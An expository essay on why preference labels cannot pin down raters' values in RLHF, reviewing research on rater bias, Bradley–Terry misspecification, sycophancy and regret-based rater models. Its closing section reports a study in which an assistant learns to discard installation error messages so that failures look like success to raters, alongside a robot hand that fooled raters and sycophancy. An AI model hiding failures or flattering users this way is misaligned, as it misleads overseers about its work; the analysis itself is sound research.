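Knowing which rater gave which label helps with part of the problem. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) assumes that raters share one set of values but that each has a bias towards some attribute of a response, such as its length or confident tone. It proves that the labels determine the difference between any two raters' biases, provided that shared comparisons link the raters. The labels don't determine the average bias, because adding any amount to the value of the attribute and subtracting it from everyone's bias leaves the probability of every label unchanged. If a confident tone has no value but biases Dana by 3 and Eli by 5, the labels determine only the difference of 2. They would be just as probable if a confident tone were worth 3, Dana had no bias and Eli had a bias of 2.

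### How much more labels can add

Even a developer who knows the defaults and the attention multipliers may need many labels. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a label gives the most information about the value gap when the two responses are almost equally likely to be chosen. Xing shows that this information scales with the square of β, so halving attention leaves a quarter of it. At β = 0, each label is a coin toss and gives no information about value.

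Suppose one of two responses is better by one point and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. Under Xing's bound, the developer needs at least 4 labels when β is 1, at least 325 when β is 0.1, and about 32,400 when β is 0.01. A related bound covers developers who choose each comparison based on earlier answers. Choosing comparisons cleverly doesn't help if raters examine them no more closely. A few comparisons that raters examine closely can be more informative than many that they skim.

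Xing therefore suggests helping raters notice what they would otherwise miss, and recording more than their choices. To illustrate the second idea, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target on every trial. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

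Companies that collect labels often record response times already, so this would be easy to try. But judging angles is very different from judging medical advice, and a rater who overlooks an error may well answer quickly. Response times also don't address defaults, because a fast choice of C is consistent with both a rater who values confidence and one who was fooled by it.

The same data contain something that looks like a default. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same as the effect of a full step in the true gap. Xing notes that the looking may result from a choice already forming rather than cause it.

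### How far Bradley–Terry resembles the greedy planner

Unlike the greedy pair, the Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes. But if raters share a consistent bias towards some kind of response, the fitted score includes that bias exactly as it would include a value. In this sense, fitting Bradley–Terry selects a noisy version of the greedy pair.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this with biases they had planted. They added a signature to each answer in a public dataset and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured answers signed with women's names. A small language model signed with such names half the time before training and 96% of the time after direct preference optimisation on the simulated labels. Their method removed 81–95% of the shifts they had planted, but only because they had specified which attributes to treat as biases.

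*Sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's mistaken belief, may arise in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compare responses that agree with a user's false belief with responses that correct it. They prove that if the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores the agreeing responses higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive, whatever the raters' reasons for favouring agreement. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution, not a failure of reward modelling.

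They also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question in a factual set. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This confirms that optimisation follows the scores, but it does not show that the raters' labels caused the higher scores for agreement, since a reward model that fails to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones might also score agreement higher.

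The likeness to the greedy planner is only partial. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, a reward function assigns rewards to actions in particular states, so it can favour the left-hand response on one screen and the right-hand response on the next. This lets the greedy pair fit any behaviour. A Bradley–Terry score belongs to a response and has to be the same wherever the response appears. If raters see two copies of one response and pick the left-hand copy 60% of the time, no score can account for it, because both copies have the same score.

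Scores also have to be consistent across pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with its own log-odds, but only nine score differences are free to vary. Around any cycle, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, the log-odds must add up to zero. They do in the medicine example (1 − 2 + 1) but not in Xing's example of uneven attention. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that if most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward model, Bradley–Terry or otherwise, can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair.

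Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Xing dropped ties and pairs with few votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. By a measure based on squared log-odds, 4.2% of the pattern was cyclic. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. Pooling votes from many people and prompts can itself create cycles, and the result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Still, the cyclic part was small, so a single score per chatbot could capture most of the pattern in these votes, whether it came from value or bias.

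Reward models have limited capacity too. They score a response from an internal representation of it, so two responses with the same representation get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which raters prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. A model whose representation merges the first and third answers must predict an even split between them, while a model that keeps all three apart faces a cycle that no scores can fit. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for representations of intermediate size.

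A reward model therefore doesn't absorb every regularity in the labels, whereas the greedy planner would. It misses whatever it can't represent, which has no necessary connection with what raters value. If it couldn't detect a confident tone, it would rank the three medicine answers more sensibly. But the tone is probably easier to detect than the medical error, and a model that detected only the tone would have nothing to offset the tone's effect on its ranking.

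### The objection that such raters are absurd

Nobody who employs raters thinks that they hate good answers and deliberately choose bad ones, or that they care about nothing. One might therefore dismiss the problem as purely philosophical, like doubting whether other people have minds.

Developers are right to exclude such raters, but they can't justify doing so from the labels. Excluding them requires a normative assumption, like the one that fixes the sign of the scores, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such assumptions are needed.

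Excluding the absurd raters also leaves much unsettled. In the medicine example, it removes two rows of the table, but c, the part of the tone's effect that counts as value, can still be anywhere from 0 to 3. Depending on c, C could be the best answer or the worst. Raters across this whole range are ordinary people: some like a confident answer for its own sake, some are misled by it, and for many, both are probably partly true.

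Length raises the same difficulty. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) represents a rater's preferences as a probability distribution over texts, roughly the texts the rater would want to see written. Its simulated rater was built from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under the standard Bradley–Terry rule, this rater chose sentences of 20 tokens or fewer over sentences of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time, because each extra token lowers a sentence's total probability. Adjusting the rule for length reduced the figure to 5%. The same underlying preferences therefore led to opposite choices under the two rules, and a developer who assumed the wrong rule could conclude that a rater who prefers long sentences prefers short ones.

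Organisations that work with comparison data already have to make such judgements. In 2024 LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, began publishing a second ranking of chatbots that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. Adding these features to the Bradley–Terry regression attributes part of a chatbot's success to style rather than quality. LMSYS (2024) concedes that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the adjustment to emotional tone and emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Readers should prefer the ranking with this adjustment only if they think warmth distracts from the content rather than being part of a good answer.

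In training, the same decision changes the model's behaviour. Ferrara and colleagues trained a small language model on labels from 227 real annotators, who tended to choose longer answers. Standard direct preference optimisation made the model's answers about 96 tokens longer on average. Treating the annotators' preference for length as a bias removed about half of that increase. They acknowledge that a longer answer is sometimes better. They call the choice of which attributes to treat as biases normative, and recommend that developers involve the people it affects.

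## Misspecification and underdetermination told apart

Two developers can agree about every label and still disagree about whether raters value long answers or merely tend to pick them. At least one of them has the wrong rater model, which statisticians normally call misspecification. Whether enough data would reveal the mistake depends on which part of the model is wrong, although the term suggests that it would.

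### Three situations

A clerk who weighs parcels with the packaging on might assume that the scale is accurate to within 10 grams. If the same parcel weighs 4.8 kg, then 5.1 kg, then 4.9 kg, the clerk can see that the assumption is wrong, which makes this a case of *detectable misspecification*.

The clerk also wants to know what the contents weigh without the packaging. This weight is *underdetermined* because every way of dividing the total between contents and packaging predicts the same readings, so more weighings or a better scale won't settle it.

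The clerk might then assume that the packaging weighs nothing. This gives the contents a definite weight, and further weighings make that figure more precise, even if the packaging actually weighs a kilogram. The assumption is an *untestable restriction* because it picks one answer to an underdetermined question, and no reading on the scale can show whether that answer is right. The restriction may still be sensible, and for a piano in a cardboard box it is nearly true, but the clerk can check it only by opening the box.

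RLHF relies on two assumptions about raters when it uses the Bradley–Terry model. The first is that the log-odds of a rater preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' scores, which labels can contradict. The second is that the score measures value, or r = βV, and no labels can contradict that. In the medicine example, the rater who fell for a confident tone fits the first assumption perfectly but violates the second.

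### Testing the form

Labels contradict the formula most plainly when they form a cycle. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Each frequency has log-odds of 0.85, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.54, but the formula requires them to sum to zero. If the developer collects equally many labels on each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair. The scores are equal because the responses have identical records, each winning 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, and the loss has only one minimum, apart from a constant that can be added to every score.

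Any analyst can see this error. With 100 labels on each pair, the fitted model predicts 50 wins, give or take about 5, but the analyst counts about 70. More labels make the mismatch more obvious.

These labels rule out more than the Bradley–Terry formula. Anyone who ranks the three responses consistently can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The three frequencies can therefore add up to at most 200% in any population of such people, but here they add up to 210%. So the cycle cannot come from pooling raters who each have a stable ranking, or who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Perhaps raters judge one pair on accuracy, another on tone and the third on length. The labels still don't determine the raters' values, because Xing's construction can reconcile any values with these labels by giving each pair its own default.

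Pukdee and colleagues state that labels have the Bradley–Terry form if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair a and b, the ratio of how often a beats b in the dataset to how often b beats a is h(a)/h(b). The score is then the logarithm of h.

One way to meet the condition is to draw winners and losers independently. Suppose a developer takes every "chosen" answer from a strong language model and every "rejected" answer from a weak one. Answer a makes up 30% of the strong model's output and 10% of the weak model's, and answer b makes up 10% and 20%. The dataset then contains a beating b with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and b beating a with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So a wins six times out of seven, and the gap between the scores is

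log(0.3/0.1) − log(0.1/0.2) = log 6 ≈ 1.79.

The labels here follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, even though nobody compared the answers. The score measures how much more often the strong model produces a given answer than the weak model does. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever choice probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, some dataset with independent winners and losers would produce the same probabilities. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that a score measures anyone's values.

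They also treat a failure of the condition as a warning sign. If someone writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the two are far from independent, and the developer should suspect that the formula does not fit. They suggest standard tests of independence for simple cases but expect these to be difficult on real text.

When no scores fit the real choice probabilities, training still converges to a definite result. Pukdee and colleagues show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often the developer compared it. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the real one by that measure. In the cycle, the constant is 0.611 and the smallest possible divergence is 0.082, so the loss cannot fall below 0.693, which is the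 loss from guessing.

The ranking can depend on the mix of comparisons, as in Xing's example of uneven attention. If the developer compares A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs in the cycle, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last.

In one of their simulations, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on two sets of choice probabilities, only one of which had the Bradley–Terry form. Both sets had the same nearest Bradley–Terry distribution. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set with the Bradley–Terry form and 6.6 for the other. The learned scores came about equally close to the same target in both cases. A developer would therefore not notice the misspecification from the scores alone, and has to compare predicted choice frequencies with actual ones.

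Conclusions that depend on the Bradley–Terry formula can fail badly when the labels do not fit it. Shapira and colleagues proved their result about sycophancy for labels that fit, and they give a counterexample for labels that do not. The counterexample has two answers that agree with the user's false belief and two that correct it. One agreeing answer beats one correcting answer 98% of the time, while the other three such pairings favour correction. The average log-odds favour agreement because of that one lopsided pair, yet the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the correcting answers the higher average score.

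### Whether developers can run the test

Statistical tests can check whether a set of comparisons conforms to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), for example, develops one and analyses its worst-case performance. But a test needs suitable data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast a chatbot ranking, where 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times, with ordinary RLHF data, where each response typically appears in one comparison. Isolated pairs contain no cycles, so separate scores for each response could fit any frequencies. The only check comes from requiring the reward model to score similar responses similarly, and then a poor fit may come from the network rather than the formula. To test the formula itself, the developer would have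 to collect repeated comparisons that overlap.

Such data might well contain cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* considers three or more raters whose rankings come from a Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. The probability of at least one majority cycle among the responses approaches 1 very quickly as the number of responses grows. But one cycle among thousands of responses may matter little, and Xing found only a small cyclic part in Chatbot Arena votes.

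Sun and colleagues argue that RLHF does not need the exact formula. If a developer only wants to pick the best of several responses, any score that ranks them correctly is enough. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost, and compare it with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 experimental runs. They assume that raters choose the better response at least half the time, and more reliably as the difference in value grows, to connect the order in the labels with the order of real value.

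This replaces the logistic curve with almost any rising curve, which leaves far fewer ways for the assumed form to be wrong. It still assumes that raters tend to prefer the more valuable answer. Raters who usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one violate that assumption, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn the wrong order, just as a Bradley–Terry model would.

Pooling raters with different values causes both detectable misspecification and underdetermination. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values and a common β. An average of such models is not generally a Bradley–Terry model, so a single fit describes what they call a "mythical" user, and the misfit may be detectable from overlapping comparisons. To see the underdetermination, suppose β is 5, one user in ten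 prefers a to b by 1, and the other nine prefer b by 0.06. Then a wins 48% of the comparisons, although its average value is higher by 0.046. It would win just as often if every user preferred b by 0.014, so one comparison per user is not enough to determine which answer is better on average. Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. If each user makes one comparison and β is large, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, and can grow exponentially with β once the developer limits how far the model may drift from the original.

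### The misspecification view

Many researchers treat a wrong rater model, or a wrong planner in inverse reinforcement learning, as an engineering problem. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People have values, and some true process turns those values into choices.
2. The formula that the developer assumes only approximates that process.
3. An error in the formula causes an error in the inferred values, and researchers can work out how large.
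4. Developers should therefore find out which errors do harm and improve the formula where they do.

Steinhardt and Evans made an early case for taking such errors seriously. A model trained to predict actions can do that well while being badly wrong about values. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but small mistakes about how the person pursues it could easily predict less accurately.

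They also simulated a case in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. One model assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the model explained her whole record by a high level of noise, and its estimate of whether she cared returned roughly to where it started. A second model, which allowed for a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The data could distinguish the two models, but someone who had only the first might not have realised that anything was wrong, because it could explain her behaviour as noise. A Bradley–Terry fit also treats the 70% cycle as noise, as if raters were undecided.

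Bob, a harder example from Steinhardt and Evans, is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. They do not think this means he values smoking, since addiction or denial might explain it. But the theory that he does value it accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones that never occur. They call this a "more profound" kind of misspecification, which is underdetermination in the terms used here, and conclude that standard methods would not find Bob's true values even with unlimited data.

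### How far errors spread

Four papers have tried to work out how much harm a wrong formula does. All four study people acting in an environment rather than comparing responses, so their numbers do not apply directly to RLHF.

Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that using a Boltzmann model for people with other biases harmed the inference of their values far more than the biases themselves did. In one grid, a simulated person who looked only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away to see. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

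Two papers addressed the general question in December 2022. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first proved that, when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the assumed model predicts and still lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward function. In the proof, the person's behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

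Their good news depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that once an action has become less attractive as some reward increases, a further increase never makes it more attractive. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. Simulations with short-sighted or misinformed agents showed this pattern, and so did an experiment with ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved.

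The experimenters knew the right answer because they had placed the landing pad, but a developer who uses RLHF does not know it. Hong and colleagues also assume that, given the true model of the person, the data determine a single reward function, and they call identifiability "orthogonal" to their subject.

A more basic difficulty with using the bound in RLHF is that it requires the divergence at the raters' true values, which nobody can calculate without already knowing those values. Suppose a concise answer is worth one point more to raters than a padded one, but length biases them by two points toward the padded answer, and β is 1. They choose the padded answer 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts 27% at their true values, a divergence of 0.46. At the fitted scores it predicts 73%, so the divergence is zero. The developer can calculate only the divergence at the fitted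 scores, which is zero despite the raters' bias.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which modelling errors are harmless. If the observer only wants to know which behaviour is best for the person, assuming Boltzmann rationality is safe as long as the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. If the observer needs to rank every possible policy correctly, that assumption is safe only when nothing but β is wrong. Assuming that people act perfectly is safe only if they do. None of the standard models is safe if the observer is wrong about how heavily people discount the future or how their environment works.

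*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how much an error in the model of behaviour can distort the inferred reward. It uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1. For any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an error in the reward arbitrarily close to 1. This is because someone who barely cares which option they get chooses almost at random, and so does someone with exactly the opposite values who cares just as little. A tiny error in the model is enough to mistake one for the other.

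An arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor can also cause an error of at least 0.5. Potential shaping, the refundable deposit described earlier, cancels out only if the observer uses the right discount factor. Otherwise, part of the deposit is left over, and this remainder can be arbitrarily large because behaviour does not limit the size of the deposit. This particular problem does not arise when raters compare two finished responses, because nothing is discounted.

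Skalse and Abate criticised the earlier work of Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward function, for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined, and for measuring distance in a way that can count two opposite reward functions as close. The last criticism is fair, but their own measure ignores scale, so it counts mistaking a very slight preference for its opposite as a total failure, even though acting on that mistake may leave the person almost no worse off. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that weaker guarantees might be possible with other measures. The two sets of results are compatible, because better models help under the conditions that Hong and colleagues state, while a nearly correct model guarantees very little without such conditions.

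### The hidden-assumption view

The argument that follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper starts from what labels contain:

1. At most, labels reveal the probability of each choice.
2. Every reward function yields exactly those probabilities under some rater model.
3. Labels therefore cannot favour the true rater model over a false one that matches them equally well.
4. A developer who settles on one rater model has made a normative assumption, even if the model happens to be true.

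The argument here is consistent with raters having values and with one rater model being true. Supporters of the misspecification view can accept both claims too. Skalse and Abate cite the impossibility result as related work and do not dispute it.

The two views disagree about repair. Rohin Shah, introducing Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* in his series on value learning, suggests that developers could start with an imperfect model of human biases and improve it as they notice failures. Developers do work like this when, for example, they notice that a chatbot flatters people, decide that people do not really want flattery, and change the training. But if raters' labels favoured the flattering answers, the developers cannot have learned of the failure from those labels. They relied on their own view of what people want, which may well be right and which Armstrong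 and Mindermann would call a normative assumption.

The misspecification view is well supported whenever the model's form is wrong, because we can then use labels both to detect the problem and to test whether a new model predicts better. But if the form is right and the link to value is wrong, I see no way to answer the hidden-assumption view using labels alone.

### Whether "misspecification" still fits

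In the padded-answer example, the developer's model is not misspecified in the usual statistical sense, because scores one point apart reproduce the choice frequency exactly.

Skalse and Abate use the word more broadly. They define a model of behaviour as a function from rewards to data, and call it misspecified if it differs from the true function, whether or not the difference can be detected in the data. Their definition of robustness covers only undetectable errors, because it requires that the assumed model can reproduce everything the true process might produce. The developer's model is misspecified in this broader sense because it maps the raters' real values to the wrong frequencies.

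Their framework also shows what every traceless error looks like. Let f be the assumed model, g the true process and R the rater's values. If f can reproduce the data, some reward function R′ satisfies f(R′) = g(R). Call the change from R to R′ a transformation t. Then

g(R) = f(t(R)),

so the rater behaves exactly like someone who follows the assumed formula but has the altered values t(R). Fitting the formula recovers t(R), up to whatever ambiguity f itself leaves. Skalse and Abate prove that the error is harmless exactly when t never changes the reward function in a way that matters for its intended use. If raters are merely more careful than the developer assumed, t multiplies every value by the same positive number and their order survives. If length biases them, t adds points to long answers and may reverse the order. This lemma does not depend on actions or environments, so it applies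 to labels as well.

The broader sense is legitimate, and it is useful for asking how much harm a given error would do. But it doesn't require a gap between predicted and actual choices that a better model can reduce, and that gap is what makes misspecification an ordinary problem in statistics.

The developer can still use the labels to work out how large a bias would have to be to change a conclusion. The padded answer leads by one point, so the concise answer is better if raters' bias toward length exceeds one point. The developer needs evidence other than the labels to find out whether it does.

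## What raters believe and cannot see when they compare

Regardless of the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons seem to have an advantage over observed behaviour. People have to plan in order to act, and poor planning can disguise their goals. A rater only has to look at two results and pick the better one, so planning mistakes should not affect the labels.

In the poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, what we can learn about Alice's goals from her call depends on what she thinks Bob is holding. If we instead show her two finished hands with all the cards face up, one she wins and one Bob wins, her guess about his cards no longer matters, and her choice is much better evidence of what she wants.

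Marklund and Van Roy (2024) suggest in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that separating a person's goals from their beliefs may require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations. Their reason is that a trajectory shown to a rater includes outcomes as well as actions, and actions alone don't necessarily show whether a person's goals are being met.

But the argument holds only if Alice can see all the cards and both hands are over. If we stop the hands before the last bet, she has to guess how each would have ended, and if we hide some of the cards, she has to guess what happened. Her label then depends on her beliefs as well as her values.

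### What happens after the clip ends

In much of the early work on RLHF, raters compared short clips of a robot or a game character. Researchers usually assumed that raters judged each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards earned within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenged this assumption with a simple case. A robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching its goal. Two clips each show two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, and raters should split evenly if the assumption holds. But every step in the first clip is the best available, while every step in the second is a mistake. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

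Knox and colleagues proposed that raters respond to a clip's *regret*, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = V\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given state. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, so V\*(start) is −5. The robot that walks towards the goal ends three steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The robot that walks away ends seven steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we put these regrets into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of partial returns, with the lower regret winning more often, raters choose the first clip 98% of the time.

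Knox and colleagues then asked what each kind of rater would reveal with unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips. Labels from raters who follow the regret model always determine which policies are best, even if the raters never make mistakes. Labels based on partial return can fail to do so in three situations:

- Raters make no mistakes. A gamble with even chances of winning 11 or losing 10 is worth taking, and one with even chances of winning 9 or losing 10 is not. But raters who compare only the outcomes, and always pick the better one, give the same labels in both cases.
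- The task can end early. If every step costs a point, the robot should hurry to the goal, and if every step earns a point, it should never arrive. Switching from one to the other adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the labels stay the same.
- Each clip is a single step, as in the best-known uses of RLHF on language models. The labels then say nothing about how heavily to discount the future.

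To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They first taught participants the rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 labels from 50 participants. On labels held back for testing, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave participants' actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. Neither predicts individual choices well, but the regret model improves on guessing by considerably more.

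The regret model also led to better driving when Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from small batches of these labels, producing near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model did. With large batches, both models produced near-optimal policies.

The experimenters could test which rater model predicted the labels better because they had set the rewards themselves. A developer who doesn't know the rewards can't use this test to correct the misspecification, because if each step's reward is set to minus its regret, the partial-return model reproduces a regret-based rater's choices exactly. Marklund and Van Roy show that this substitution is harmless if the rater understands the environment correctly, because the substitute rewards rank policies in the same order as the real ones.

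The regret model also requires raters to plan, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. To judge a clip by its regret, a rater has to know how well the best possible play would go from the clip's first state and from its last. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and they liken this to the assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate optimal or nearly optimal behaviour. Recognising a good move is often easier than finding one, but a rater who can't see ten moves ahead may fail at both.

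### One goal and two beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy examined this weakness in 2024. In their introductory example, two people want a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One knows that the walls are solid, while the other believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

For example, suppose the treasure is in cell 7 of a row of seven cells and the robot is in cell 2. Each step subtracts one point. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to cell 1, and in clip B it takes two steps right, to cell 4. The person who knows about the walls expects six more steps after A and three after B, so the totals are −7 and −5, and B is better by 2. The person who believes the row wraps around expects one more step after A and three after B, so the totals are −2 and −5, and A is better by 3. With β = 1, the first person chooses B 88% of the time and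 the second chooses A 95% of the time, although both want the same thing.

If the developer's system correctly represents the walls as solid and uses the regret model to interpret the second person's labels, it wrongly infers that this person likes the left-hand edge, when the labels actually reflect a false belief about the walls.

Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

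rewards in the clip + V(end),

where V is now the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The developer fits the rewards and V together from the labels. Their theorem shows that this recovers the rater's goals under two conditions. First, some reward function must describe what the rater wants over the long run. Second, the rater must judge each clip by imagining how events would continue from it, according to one fixed picture of the robot and the world. The picture can be false, but in it the influence of where a clip ended must eventually fade.

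The method can separate a rater's goals from their beliefs because the beliefs affect a clip's score only through its final state. When two clips end in the same place, the rater's estimates of the future cancel, and the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the paired clips ended in different places, and fewer when they ended in the same place.

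The table gives their results for unlimited labels and a developer who knows how the environment really works. "Recovered" means that the learned rewards match the rater's goals.

| How the rater judges clips | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes regret | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Recovered | Not in general | Recovered |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
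| Regret, with false beliefs | Not recovered | Not recovered | Not recovered |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not in general | Not in general | Recovered |

A better rater model therefore corrects for false beliefs about the future if those beliefs affect choices in the way the bootstrapped return describes. The third row is different because a rater who judges by regret and believes in wrapping gives exactly the same labels as one who adds up rewards and enjoys seeing the robot push against the left-hand wall. More labels can't distinguish the two, and a robot trained on the second interpretation would stay at the wall.

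Chatbot answers are a harder case than robot clips because the state at the end of an exchange includes everything written so far. Two different answers therefore never end in the same state, and the rater's estimates of what follows never cancel. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and a rater prefers the answer that recommends evening exercise to the one that recommends less coffee. The rater may like the answer itself or may expect the advice to work. The label score includes both, and would be the same even if the expectation were false.

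Knox and colleagues point out that regret and partial return give the same predictions when two clips start in the same state, end in a terminal state and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the developer treats the answer as the end of the episode, so this difficulty does not arise in the formal model. But for the person who asked, the consequences of the advice come later.

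### What the rater cannot see

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding the ball, and the raters rewarded it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. Their rater sees only part of the system's behaviour, forms a belief about the rest, and uses that belief to average the value of everything that might have happened. The rater then chooses between these averages by the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer fits a score to the labels as if the rater had seen everything. When the same behaviour always produces the same observations, this score measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater. It fits the labels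 perfectly, so the developer cannot detect the error from them.

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally, in which case the log shows whether it succeeded, or it can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

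Suppose stopping after the drivers is worth 0 to the user, a reported failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because nobody will know to fix it. A rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, so they value it at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. With β = 1, this rater prefers the short log to the one with the error message 98% of the time. RLHF then scores a hidden failure at −1.2 instead of −6, and the assistant learns to discard error messages.

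More suspicion does not always help. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, the short log looks worth −5.4, which is worse than an open failure. This stops the assistant from hiding errors. But if the CUDA installation is so likely to fail that the assistant ought to stop after installing the drivers, the rater will suspect that stopping hides a failure. The assistant then learns to attempt the installation anyway, to show the rater a log that hides nothing.

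Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure that cover these cases. Both compare a policy with a reference policy, such as the one that is really best:

- *Deceptive inflating*: the rater overestimates the policy by more, on average, than the reference policy, and the policy looks at least as good.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the policy by less than the reference policy, but the policy is really worse. In effect, it pays to make a good impression.

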